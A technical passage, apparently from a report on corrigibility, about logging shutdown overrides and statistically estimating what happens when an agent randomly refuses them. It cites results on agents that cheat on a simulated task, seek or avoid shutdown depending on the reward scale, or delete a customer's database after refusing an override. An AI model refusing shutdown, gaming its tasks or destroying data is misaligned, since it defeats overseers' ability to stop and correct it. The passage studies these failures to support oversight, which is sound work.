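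Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, on-policy algorithms store the action the agent chose, while off-policy algorithms can store either that action or the one executed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists two more options: storing the chosen action with a penalty whenever the system replaces it, or storing both this penalised record and the executed action.

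Penalties improved training in experiments with a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, but a penalised reward no longer measures the outcome. With a penalty of 1 per override, "continue" would score 0.794 − 0.99 = −0.196, which measures neither the outcome of continuing nor the outcome of trying to continue. Designers who want to use penalties should record them in a separate column. Robot learning already uses both recorded interventions and penalties, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026): the HIL-SERL method stores the corrections people make when they take over, and the RLIF method gives a negative reward when a takeover starts.

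Q-learning, like Rainbow, disregards overrides only if it learns from the executed action. When designers want the agent to avoid the interference, as with the whisky, Langlois and Everitt suggest training it on the chosen action instead. This works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice in that state, not on its whole policy.

Ordinary Sarsa falls in between because it ignores overrides of its current action but accounts for later ones. In Langlois and Everitt's test with a supervisor, it chose the simulated task and cheated there for a reward of 1, half of what it would have earned by working honestly on the real task.

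Crediting the executed action gives "continue" its correct score of 0.2, provided the refusals are random. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, give a medical example in which they aren't. Rich, healthy patients always take a treatment, and poorer, sicker patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers wellbeing by 0.25. Rich patients score 0.75 with it, while poor patients score −0.25 with it and 0 without it. If half of the treated patients are rich, the treated group averages 0.25 and the untreated group 0, so the harmful treatment looks helpful. Counting only patients who followed the doctor's advice doesn't solve this, because that group still includes rich patients who were prescribed the treatment.

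Unplanned failures to follow overrides can mislead in the same way, so the data need to include why the agent executed each action as well as the action itself.

### When the record stops with the agent

A shutdown can also hide the outcome of obeying, because an agent that has shut down records nothing more. Gymnasium, a standard software library for reinforcement learning, marks the end of an episode in one of two ways (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). *Termination* means the task itself has ended, in success or failure, so the algorithm counts all later reward as 0. *Truncation* means something arbitrary, usually a time limit, cut the episode short, so the algorithm uses its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that treated time limits as terminations failed to learn the best long-run policy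 on a small grid with two goals.

Neither marker records the outcome of obeying. If the log marks the database agent's shutdown as a termination, stopping gets a value of 0 instead of 0.8, and continuing looks better at 0.2. If the log marks it as a truncation, the algorithm uses its estimate of the value of continuing. Stopping then also gets about 0.2, and the override seems to make no difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensatory reward does much the same thing deliberately, to make the agent indifferent to being stopped. But an overseer who wants to know whether the override helped needs the actual value of stopping, which is 0.8.

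Counting a missing result as 0 also makes the comparison depend on where the reward scale starts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, and some related agents. It proves that if an agent's observations may stop, the agent behaves as though it would receive a reward of 0 forever afterwards. An agent that knows its environment then avoids actions that are certain to shut it down if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks them if rewards lie between −1 and 0. In the database example, subtracting 1 from every reward turns 0.8 and 0.2 into −0.2 and −0.8. The missing record still counts as 0, so shutdown now scores higher than both.

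Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of ending at the next step falls towards zero as it runs, whatever the true chance is. All the experience it can learn from comes from times when it was still running.

Something other than the agent has to observe what happens after a shutdown. In the warehouse this might be the stock system, which shows whether the box came in. For a programming agent it might be a set of tests that runs on the code whether or not the agent finished. Outcomes also have to be measured the same way whether the agent obeys or refuses. If the tests run an hour after each shutdown but only at the end of the job after each refusal, part of the difference in results may come from the extra time.

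### The fields of the log

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) came across several of these errors while building a Microsoft system that chooses news stories for web pages, and they describe them in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. The system logs each decision as a situation, an action, a reward and the probability of choosing that action. Editors sometimes replace the system's choice, and a common mistake is to log the editors' story with the probability of the system's own choice. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this mistake in 10% of the training data, the policy's estimated performance differed from its test performance by a factor of 3. For an agent that obeys 99% of overrides, the same mistake could affect nearly every entry.

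They avoid this by recording everything except the reward when the decision is made, then adding the reward later. A log of overrides needs a few more fields.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Situation | What the agent and the operator could observe just before the signal |
| Signal | Its time, sender and content, including any repeats |
| Chosen action | What the agent was going to do before the signal reached it |
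| Executed action | What it actually did |
| Refusal probability | The chance of a planned refusal for this particular override |
| Draw | Whether the random draw called for obeying or refusing |
| Outcome | The result over a fixed period, as measured by something other than the agent |

The record should store a copy of the situation, not a link to a database that may change later. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the browsing history in 20% of entries with default values, the estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The situation field must also exclude the draw and the executed action. Adding the system's choice to the model's inputs caused the largest error they measured, a factor of 8.7.

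The log must include the draw for every override, including the ones the agent obeyed. If the draw was to obey and the agent carried on, the refusal was an unplanned failure. The refusal probability can be zero in some situations, for example when a person is standing near the robot. Micro-randomised trials record such situations too. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) lists an availability indicator alongside the history, the assignment and the outcome, and an unavailable person never receives the treatment.

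The period for recording the outcome should start at the signal and be the same length for obeyed and refused overrides, because some results arrive faster than others. A log that closes early would include breakdowns in the rain, which are obvious within minutes, but miss deliveries made at the end of the trip, so refusing would look worse than it is. On Microsoft's MSN home page, Agarwal and colleagues waited ten minutes for a click before counting the result. A warehouse might have to wait a month, since a motor that got wet today may not fail for weeks.

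## Estimating the outcome of refusal at a fixed refusal rate

Suppose a company runs many copies of a programming agent, and its log holds 100,000 overrides, one per job. For each override, a random draw determined whether the agent would obey or refuse and carry on with the job, with a known refusal probability of ε = 0.1%. Nothing else caused a refusal, so the log contains about 100 refusals. The outcome Y is 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the agent carried on with every job, 90% would pass, but the company doesn't know this figure and has to estimate it.

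The estimate would be most accurate if the agents refused every time. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show that, for a known target policy, the logging policy with the smallest error puts no probability on actions the target policy never takes. Here the target policy is to always carry on, so the best logging policy would never obey. But the company needs a stop button that works, so it has to make do with 100 refusals.

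### The direct estimate and importance weighting

Let n be the number of overrides, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the agent refused override i and 0 if it obeyed. Let m be the mean outcome after a refusal (0.9 here) and σ² the variance of that outcome. If each outcome is either 0 or 1, then σ² = m(1 − m) = 0.09.

The direct estimate is the average result of the refused jobs. An average of K independent results has a variance of σ²/K, and K is about nε, so

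$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{direct}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon} = \frac{0.09}{100} = 0.0009$$

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.03. About 95% of such logs would give an estimate between 0.84 and 0.96.

Importance weighting gives each refusal a weight of 1/ε = 1,000:

$$\hat{m}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Z_i}{\varepsilon}\, Y_i$$

Each term equals Y/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its average is m, as it should be. The average of its square is ε × E[Y²]/ε² = E[Y²]/ε. Subtracting m² gives the variance of one term, and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimate:

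$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{weighted}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{E[Y^2]}{\varepsilon} - m^2\right) \approx \frac{E[Y^2]}{n\varepsilon} = \frac{0.9}{100} = 0.009$$

The standard error is now 0.095, more than three times as large, although both estimates use the same 100 refusals.

The weighted estimate's extra error comes from variation in the number of refusals. The draws produce 100 refusals on average, but the count typically varies by about 10 between logs. If there are 110 refusals and 99 of them pass, the direct estimate is 99/110 = 0.9, while the weighted estimate is 99 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.99. With 120 refusals and the same pass rate, the weighted estimate would be 1.08, which is impossible for a proportion.

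*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) splits the error of weighting into these two sources. The mean squared error is (V₁ + V₂)/n, where V₁ depends on the noise in the results and V₂ on their average size. For the programming agent, V₁ = σ²/ε = 90 and V₂ = m²(1 − ε)/ε ≈ 809. The direct estimate has almost no V₂ error, so weighting needs about a million overrides to be as accurate as the direct estimate is with 100,000.

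Li and colleagues also show that the direct estimate is itself a weighted estimate that uses the observed refusal rate in place of the true one. With 110 refusals, the observed rate is 0.11%, so each refusal gets a weight of 909 instead of 1,000, and the estimate returns to 0.9. The observed rate does better than the known probability it estimates because it reflects how many refusals this log happens to contain, and dividing by it cancels the chance variation in that number.

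The effect of the override also depends on the outcome of obeying, but estimating that outcome adds almost no error. If 80% of the 99,900 obeyed jobs end well, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.1 percentage points.

### Self-normalising and baselines

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Writing wᵢ = Zᵢ/ε for the weight, the estimate is

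$$\hat{m}_{\text{self-normalised}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the refusal rate ε is constant, every refusal has the same weight, 1/ε, which cancels in the self-normalised estimate and leaves the direct average. If the rate varies between situations, the self-normalised estimate corrects for how often each situation appears among the refusals, which the direct average doesn't. It still can't fall outside the range of the observed results. It is generally slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

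Ordinary weighting also depends on which result is scored as zero. If the company counts failures instead of passes, the average result is 0.1 and the standard error of weighting falls to √(0.1/100) ≈ 0.032, nearly as low as the direct estimate's. On the log with 110 refusals, weighting gives a pass rate of 0.99 and a failure rate of 0.11, which add up to 1.10. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the self-normalised estimate doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every result adds the same constant to the estimate.

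They also use the average weight to check for problems. It should be close to 1, and it typically varies by about 0.1 in a log of this size. If the company found 150 refusals, the average weight would be 1.5, which is far too high to be chance. That would probably mean that some refusals were unplanned failures or that the log had the wrong ε. The direct estimate doesn't use ε, so it wouldn't reveal either problem.

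Another way to remove the effect of the count is to subtract a baseline β from each result before weighting it, then add β back at the end:

$$\hat{m}_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(Y_i - \beta)$$

Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, once the log is large, the best baseline gives at least as small an error as self-normalising. The best baseline is β\* = Cov(w, wY)/Var(w), and its error is strictly smaller unless β\* equals the quantity being estimated. For the programming agent, the covariance is m(1/ε − 1) and the variance of the weights is 1/ε − 1, so β\* equals m, the quantity being estimated. With a constant refusal rate, the company therefore gains nothing from the best baseline and can use the plain average.

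### Clipping large weights

Apart from self-normalising, the most prominent way to reduce the variance of weighting is clipping, according to *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026). Clipping replaces every weight above a cap M with M itself:

$$\hat{m}_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(M, w_i)\, Y_i$$

Every refusal in this log has a true weight of 1,000, so a cap of 100 cuts each weight to a tenth. The estimate then averages 0.09 instead of 0.9, which is too low by 0.81. The standard error also falls to a tenth, from 0.095 to 0.0095, so someone who looked only at the standard error would wrongly conclude that clipping had made the estimate ten times better.

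No cap helps much. The cap with the smallest mean squared error is about 989, which lowers the typical error from 0.0948 to 0.0943. Finding that cap would require knowing m. Clipping the weights and then rescaling them to sum to one restores the direct average, because the weights are all equal.

Clipping is useful when a few weights are far larger than the rest. Suppose the refusal rate were 1% for nearly all overrides but 0.001% for one override in a thousand. A single refusal in the rare group would have a weight of 100,000 and could raise the estimate by 1. Capping the weights at 100 prevents this and introduces a bias of at most 0.001. Even then, the result can depend heavily on the cap. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes choosing the cap as difficult in practice, because a high cap leaves the variance large and a cap near zero pulls every estimate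 towards zero.

### Adding a model of the outcome

The estimates so far ignore everything the log records about the obeyed jobs. A *doubly robust* estimate uses it, by starting from a model's prediction for every job and correcting the prediction where a refusal provides a real result. For an agent that always carries on, the formula in Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, becomes

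$$\hat{m}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}(x_i) + \frac{Z_i}{\varepsilon}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{r}(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here xᵢ is the recorded situation and r̂(xᵢ) is the predicted result of refusing in it. Every job contributes its prediction, and a refused job also contributes 1,000 times the difference between the actual result and the prediction.

The doubly robust estimate becomes ordinary weighting if the model always predicts 0, and the baseline estimate if the model predicts the same β for every job. Even a rough guess removes most of the extra error. The following table compares three logs in which exactly 90% of the refused jobs passed. The doubly robust estimate in the table uses a prediction of 0.8 for every job.

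| Estimate | 90 refusals | 100 refusals | 110 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, or self-normalised | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Weighted, with a cap of 100 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The estimate is called doubly robust because its bias is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the recorded refusal probability. If either is zero, the estimate is right on average. Suppose a programming mistake makes the agents refuse 0.11% of overrides at random while the log says 0.1%. The company then gets about 110 refusals every time. The model alone would give 0.8, which is too low by 0.1. Weighting is permanently too high by 0.09, while the doubly robust estimate is too high by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

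Dudík and colleagues tested the three approaches on nine standard classification datasets. They kept the result for one randomly chosen answer per example, hid the rest, and repeated this 500 times. The model alone was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimate had a smaller typical error than weighting.

Whether a model beats the direct average depends on how much of the outcome it can predict. With the correct ε, the variance that Dudík and colleagues derive is

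$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{DR}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[r(x)] + \frac{E[\sigma^2(x)]}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,E[\Delta(x)^2]\right)$$

where r(x) is the true average result of refusing in situation x, σ²(x) is the remaining noise in that situation, and Δ(x) is the model's error. Only the variation between situations escapes division by ε.

At one extreme, every job has the same 90% chance of passing and nothing in the log predicts which will fail. E[σ²(x)] is then 0.09 even with a perfect model, and the standard error is 0.03, no better than that of the plain average. At the other extreme, 90% of jobs are certain to pass, the rest are certain to fail, and the model predicts every outcome correctly. Both terms with ε in the denominator then vanish, and the standard error falls to √(0.09/100,000) ≈ 0.001, the same as if the agent had refused all 100,000 overrides.

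Most real jobs lie between these cases, and the company can't fit such a model from this log because its 100 refusals include only about ten failures, too few to learn what failing jobs have in common. Fitting the model to the same refusals used to correct it would also violate the analysis's assumption that the model comes from separate data. A doubly robust estimate is worth using when the company already has a predictor from another source, such as simulated jobs. Rare refusals remain a problem even with better prediction. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) notes that the variance of the doubly robust estimate still grows in proportion to one over the probability of the action, which here is refusal.

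*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2017) proposes SWITCH, an estimator that uses weighting (or the doubly robust formula) where weights are small and the model alone where they exceed a threshold. On ten datasets, the doubly robust version beat the other methods tested. With a constant refusal rate, however, every weight is on the same side of the threshold, so SWITCH uses the same method for the whole log. Its automatic rule for choosing the method assumes the largest model error that the reward scale allows. Under that rule, the company would switch to the model only if it expected fewer than about one refusal.

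### Effective sample size

The log has 100,000 entries, but they give far less information about the outcome of refusing than 100,000 refusals would. The *effective sample size* measures how much they give. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) define it in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* as the number of results, taken directly from the policy of interest, that would give an estimate with the same variance. For the programming agent, these would be results from jobs on which it was certain to refuse.

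Computing this exactly requires variances that nobody knows, so most people use an approximation based on the weights:

$$\mathrm{ESS} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With K refusals of weight 1,000 each, this is (1,000K)² / (1,000²K) = K, so the effective sample size is the number of refusals, about 100. If the weights varied, it would be smaller than K, because a few large weights would dominate the sum.

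Elvira and colleagues consider the approximation poor, and the programming agent example illustrates some of the reasons. The formula describes the self-normalised estimate but gives the same result for ordinary weighting. Ordinary weighting has about ten times the variance, so its effective sample size by the original definition is about 10. The formula ignores bias, so clipping every weight from 1,000 to 100 leaves the result at 100, although the clipped estimate is 0.09. The result is also never below 1, however bad the estimate is.

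### Limits that no estimator can beat

The direct estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and it is natural to ask whether a cleverer formula could get more out of the same log. Li and colleagues prove a limit for a single situation that keeps recurring. They consider all outcome distributions with a mean between 0 and R_max and a variance of at most σ², and ask how small an estimator can keep its mean squared error in the worst case. For a target policy that always refuses, the answer is never below

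$$\frac{1}{4}\max\left(R_{\max}^2\,(1-\varepsilon)^n,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon}\right)$$

The term (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that the log contains no refusals. With 100,000 overrides it is negligible, and the lower limit on the typical error is √(0.0009/4) = 0.015, half the typical error of the direct estimate. Li and colleagues also show that the factor of ¼ disappears as the log grows, so in the long run no estimator has a better worst case than the direct one. With only 1,000 overrides, the log has a 37% chance of containing no refusals, and the worst-case typical error is at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

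The same reasoning applies to several kinds of situation if each recurs often enough for the analyst to average its refusals separately. Suppose a warehouse robot meets ten equally common kinds of rain, and the kind of rain fully determines whether it breaks down. Over 100,000 overrides, the robot refuses about ten times in each kind of rain. One refusal is enough to show what happens in that kind, so the error is practically zero. This fits the formula, since there is no noise within any kind of rain.

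Programming jobs are different, because hardly any two are alike. Wang and colleagues study situations that seldom recur and make no assumption that similar ones have similar outcomes. Once n is large enough, the mean squared error in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + R_{\max}^2}{700\,n\varepsilon}$$

The new term, R_max², depends on how large the rewards can be and remains even if σ² is zero. To see why, suppose that each job's result is fixed if the agent carries on, so some jobs would certainly pass and others would certainly fail. Each refusal shows the company the result for one job, which it will never see again. Without a model linking that job to others, the company learns nothing definite about the 99,900 jobs on which the agent obeyed. Its 100 refusals are a random sample from a large collection of fixed but unknown values.

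The proof of this bound uses a similar observation. Wang and colleagues give each situation an average reward of either R_max or 0, chosen at random and then fixed, with no other noise. If every situation appears only once, the data look just like data with random noise. Telling them apart would require refusing twice in the same situation and checking whether the results match. Variation between jobs therefore adds as much error to the estimate as noise would, and the size of that variation depends on R_max.

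Wang and colleagues conclude that, for situations like these, nothing can improve on ordinary weighting in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This is compatible with the advice to use the direct average because the constant can be large, as the 700 in the formula allows. For the programming agent, the direct average has a tenth of the mean squared error of weighting, which matters a lot to a company that would otherwise have to collect a million overrides. The bound also doesn't apply if a model can learn how the outcome depends on the situation, as in the case where a perfect predictor reduced the standard error to 0.001.

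### Several overrides in one episode

A long job may involve more than one override. Suppose an operator sends three redirections during each job, the agent refuses each one independently with 1% probability, and the company wants to know what would happen if the agent refused all three. The expected numbers in a million jobs are as follows.

| Overrides refused | Jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 970,299 |
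| One | 29,403 |
| Two | 297 |
| All three | 1 |

The importance weight for the whole job is the product of the weights for its decisions, 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. With H overrides, the variance of the direct estimate is about σ²/(nε^H). Reaching a standard error of 0.03 would require 100 jobs in which the agent refused all three overrides, and so about 100 million jobs in total.

This is an extreme form of the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of weighting can grow as fast as 2^H, and that self-normalising can still need on the order of 2^H episodes to shrink its error by a constant factor. With a refusal rate of 1%, the number of jobs needed grows as 100^H. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating each complete sequence of situations and actions as a single action, and show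 that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable.

One common remedy weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. A reward that arrives after the first refusal has a weight of 100, and only rewards after the third have a weight of a million. This helps if most of the reward comes early, but not if it comes from a test at the end of the job. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this weighting doesn't always reduce the variance, even in standard problems.

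*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) offers a more ambitious remedy, which replaces the product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. If many paths lead to the same state, the analyst can combine the data from all of them. For example, if an agent at the third override is in much the same position whether it refused the first two or never received them, jobs with only one override can help to estimate what happens after the third refusal. But if refusing twice is the only way to reach that position, the logging policy visits it 10,000 times less often than an agent that always refuses, and the ratio is as large as the product for those two refusals. A review by Yin, Wang and Wang, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), accordingly lists finite ratios for both states and actions among the standard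 assumptions.

Drawing once per job, as the robot does once per trip, avoids the product. At a refusal rate of 1%, a standard error of 0.03 then requires 10,000 jobs instead of 100 million, but the stop button doesn't work at all on the jobs drawn for refusal.

### Rare disasters

An average with a small standard error can still be far from the true value if the log contains no examples of a rare, very harmful outcome. Suppose that one refusal in a thousand ends with the programming agent deleting a customer's database, and that each deletion cancels out the value of 1,000 passing jobs. The true average outcome of refusing falls from 0.9 to about −0.1, so refusing does more harm than good. But a log with 100 refusals has a 90% chance of containing no deletion, in which case the direct estimate is still around 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03.

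The standard error is misleading because it is calculated from the spread of the results in the log, and the log contains no deletions. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, since it depends only on the weights. Elvira and colleagues make the general point that the same weights can be suitable for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another, with rare events as an example.

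What the company can do is work out which rates of disaster are compatible with seeing none. If the true rate is p, the probability of no disaster in 100 independent refusals is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If 100 refusals lead to no disasters, we can rule out only disaster rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit after K refusals without a disaster is about 3/K. If one of the 100 had ended in disaster, the limit would be about 4.7%.

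K in this formula counts only refusals, so the 99,900 obeyed overrides don't lower the limit. Importance weights don't help either, because multiplying zero disasters by 1,000 still gives zero. To exclude rates above one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 refusals without a disaster, which at ε = 0.1% would take about three million overrides. If the true rate were one in a thousand, about three of those refusals would lead to a deleted database.

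## When the most dangerous overrides are refused least

So far, the agent has refused every kind of override at the same rate, which few companies would accept. An override that stops an agent from reformatting a file can occasionally fail without much harm, but one that stops it from deleting a customer's database should almost never fail. A sensible failsafe therefore has the lowest refusal rate for the overrides that prevent the most harm, so there is the least data about what happens when the agent refuses them.

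Suppose 90% of the programming company's overrides are routine, with ε = 1%, and 10% are serious, with ε = 0.01%. If the agent carried on regardless, 90% of the routine jobs would pass their tests but only 10% of the serious ones would. The outcome of refusing is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both kinds of job have the same noise, σ² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An estimate that gives each kind its proper share has a variance of about

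$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.01} + \frac{0.1}{0.0001}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(90 + 1{,}000) = \frac{1{,}090\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

The serious tenth of the overrides accounts for 92% of this variance. If the same number of refusals were spread evenly across all overrides, the variance would be only 111σ²/n, so the uneven rates reduce accuracy about as much as discarding nine tenths of the log. The assumption of equal noise is also optimistic. If the results of serious refusals had ten times the standard deviation of the others, the serious tenth would account for 99.9% of the variance.

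In 100,000 overrides, the company can expect 900 routine refusals and one serious refusal. The chance of getting no serious refusals is 37%, since (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. Collecting 100 serious refusals would take ten million overrides.

The plain average of all refusals was the best estimate when ε was constant, but here it comes to about 0.90, because nearly all the refusals are routine. Self-normalised weighting corrects the proportions by giving each serious refusal a weight of 10,000 and each routine one a weight of 100. But if the log contains no serious refusals, all the weights are equal and the estimate is still 0.90, with a standard error of 0.01 and a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.92, which excludes the true value of 0.82. If the log contains one serious refusal and that job failed, the estimate is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.08.

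Checking the average weight, as Swaminathan and Joachims recommend, would not reveal the problem. When there are no serious refusals, the average weight is 0.9 instead of 1, but it typically varies by about 0.1 anyway with rates this uneven.

### Why the usual error rate needs a minimum refusal probability

The error of an estimate normally falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. To see when this fails, let ε(x) be the refusal probability in situation x, σ²(x) the noise there, and r(x) the average result of refusing. Without assumptions about how outcomes depend on the situation, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in a large log is

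$$\frac{1}{n}\left(E\left[\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\varepsilon(x)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}[r(x)]\right)$$

If ε(x) never falls below some fixed minimum η, a condition called *strict overlap*, then 1/ε(x) is at most 1/η and the whole expression stays finite. The company's agent satisfies this condition with η = 0.0001, so its error will eventually fall at the usual rate, but only once the log has plenty of serious refusals.

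Ordinary overlap requires only that every ε(x) be above zero. Suppose the designers replace the two categories with a ranking u that runs from 0 for the most serious override to 1 for the most harmless, and set the refusal probability to 0.01 × uᵏ. A larger k makes the agent less likely to refuse serious overrides. Every override with u above 0 has some chance of refusal, so overlap holds. But the average of 1/ε(x) is 100/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or more. The variance bound is therefore infinite even at k = 1, where the refusal probability is proportional to u.

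Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, proved a general version of this. If a quantity can be inferred only because the weights can be arbitrarily large, no estimator of it can reach the usual rate at which error shrinks as data grows. Unlimited data would reveal exactly what follows a refusal, but the estimate approaches that answer more slowly than usual.

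D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, conclude that strict overlap is necessary for any method that guarantees the usual convergence rate without assumptions about how outcomes behave. With such assumptions, an analyst can work with weaker overlap. For example, an analyst who assumes that an override has the same effect in every situation could estimate that effect from routine overrides and apply it to serious ones. That assumption is hard to defend when the designers separated the two kinds because they expected different results.

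### Refusal probabilities close to zero

How much harm small refusal probabilities do depends on how common they are. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, measure this with a tail index γ, which is greater than 1. For small t, the share of situations with a refusal probability below t is roughly proportional to

$$t^{\,\gamma - 1}$$

A larger γ means fewer situations with refusal probabilities near zero. In the ranking example, γ = 1 + 1/k, so k = 1 gives γ = 2. Ma and Wang prove that if γ is at least 2, the weighted estimate follows a bell curve in large logs. If γ is below 2, a single refusal can dominate the estimate, however large the log is.

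With k = 2, γ is 1.5. A log of 100,000 overrides then contains about 333 refusals, and the largest weight among them is typically around 4,800. If the job with that weight passes, it adds 4,800/100,000, or about 0.05, to the estimate. In a log of 100 million overrides, the largest weight is around 480,000, and the job adds about 0.005. A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the largest contribution by a factor of 10, compared with 32 at the usual 1/√n rate. In general, the error falls in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/γ). At γ = 1.5, halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

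The errors are also lopsided. They follow a Lévy stable distribution, which is symmetric only in special cases. If outcomes can't be negative and some of the most serious refusals turn out well, then at γ = 1.5 about two thirds of large logs give an estimate that is too low. A few logs include a refusal with an enormous weight, and their estimates are far too high. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable here because they are based on a symmetric bell curve. The standard bootstrap, which resamples the log with replacement, fails too. Ma and Wang instead recalculate the estimate on many random subsets that are much smaller than the log.

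Estimating a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the average doesn't avoid the slowdown. Avella Medina, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Estimating Quantile Treatments Without Strict Overlap*, find the same rate for quantiles. A company would have the same trouble estimating how bad the worst 5% of refusals are as it would estimating the average.

In *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, Dorn (2026) calls overlap that is not strict "somewhat weak" when γ is above 2 and "very weak" when γ is below 2.

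| | Strict overlap | Somewhat weak overlap | Very weak overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probabilities | Never below a fixed minimum | Can approach zero, with γ above 2 | Can approach zero, with γ below 2 |
| Ranking example | k = 0 | k between 0 and 1 | k above 1 |
| Average of 1/ε(x) | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Error in large logs | Falls as 1/√n | Falls as 1/√n | Falls more slowly |
| Ordinary 95% intervals, without clipping | Valid in large logs | Valid in large logs if the models are accurate enough | Unreliable |

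The middle column is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues, who say that the usual rate requires strict overlap. Dorn assumes a limit on how common small probabilities can be, while D'Amour and colleagues want a guarantee that holds without one.

Dorn also shows how to get valid intervals when overlap is very weak. The method uses a doubly robust estimate and raises every refusal probability below a threshold b to b, with b shrinking as the log grows. This clipping badly biases ordinary weighting, but here the model's prediction replaces most of what clipping removes. If the refusal probabilities are known, the remaining bias is at most the model's typical error in the clipped situations times the share of overrides in those situations. In simulations with γ = 1.8, Dorn's 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% of the time with 100,000.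 The error still falls more slowly than 1/√n, but the intervals are wide enough to reflect this.

The method needs an accurate model of the outcome in the situations where refusals are scarcest. Dorn's default threshold is the largest b at which the estimated standard error is at least as large as a bound on the bias. For the company's log of 100,000 overrides, this is about 0.013, which is above both refusal probabilities. No refusal can then have a weight above about 75. A serious refusal should have a weight of 10,000, so it counts for less than 1% of what it should, and the estimate for serious jobs comes almost entirely from the model. The company probably has at most one or two serious refusals to build that model from.

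### Why more detailed records can reduce overlap

A more detailed log can also push refusal probabilities toward zero. An analyst who relies on unplanned failures needs that detail, because an unrecorded cause of both the failure and the outcome would bias the estimate. But as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, extra detail usually makes overlap less plausible, because it makes the action easier to predict.

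Suppose the warehouse robot misses shutdown signals when its radio link is weak. If the log includes signal strength, the analyst may find that signals always fail below a certain strength and always work above it. No situation then contains both obeyed and refused overrides, so the analyst cannot compare the two.

D'Amour and colleagues calculate how restrictive strict overlap becomes as the number of recorded details grows. Suppose the agent refuses 1% of overrides in total and never less than 0.1% in any situation. If the log has 100 details unrelated to each other, their bound implies that refused and obeyed overrides can differ by at most 0.3 standard deviations on the average detail. With 10,000 details, the limit is 0.03. A language model's log could easily include thousands of details about the code, the task and the conversation so far. Unless these were strongly related to one another,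 strict overlap would require refused and obeyed cases to be almost identical on nearly all of them.

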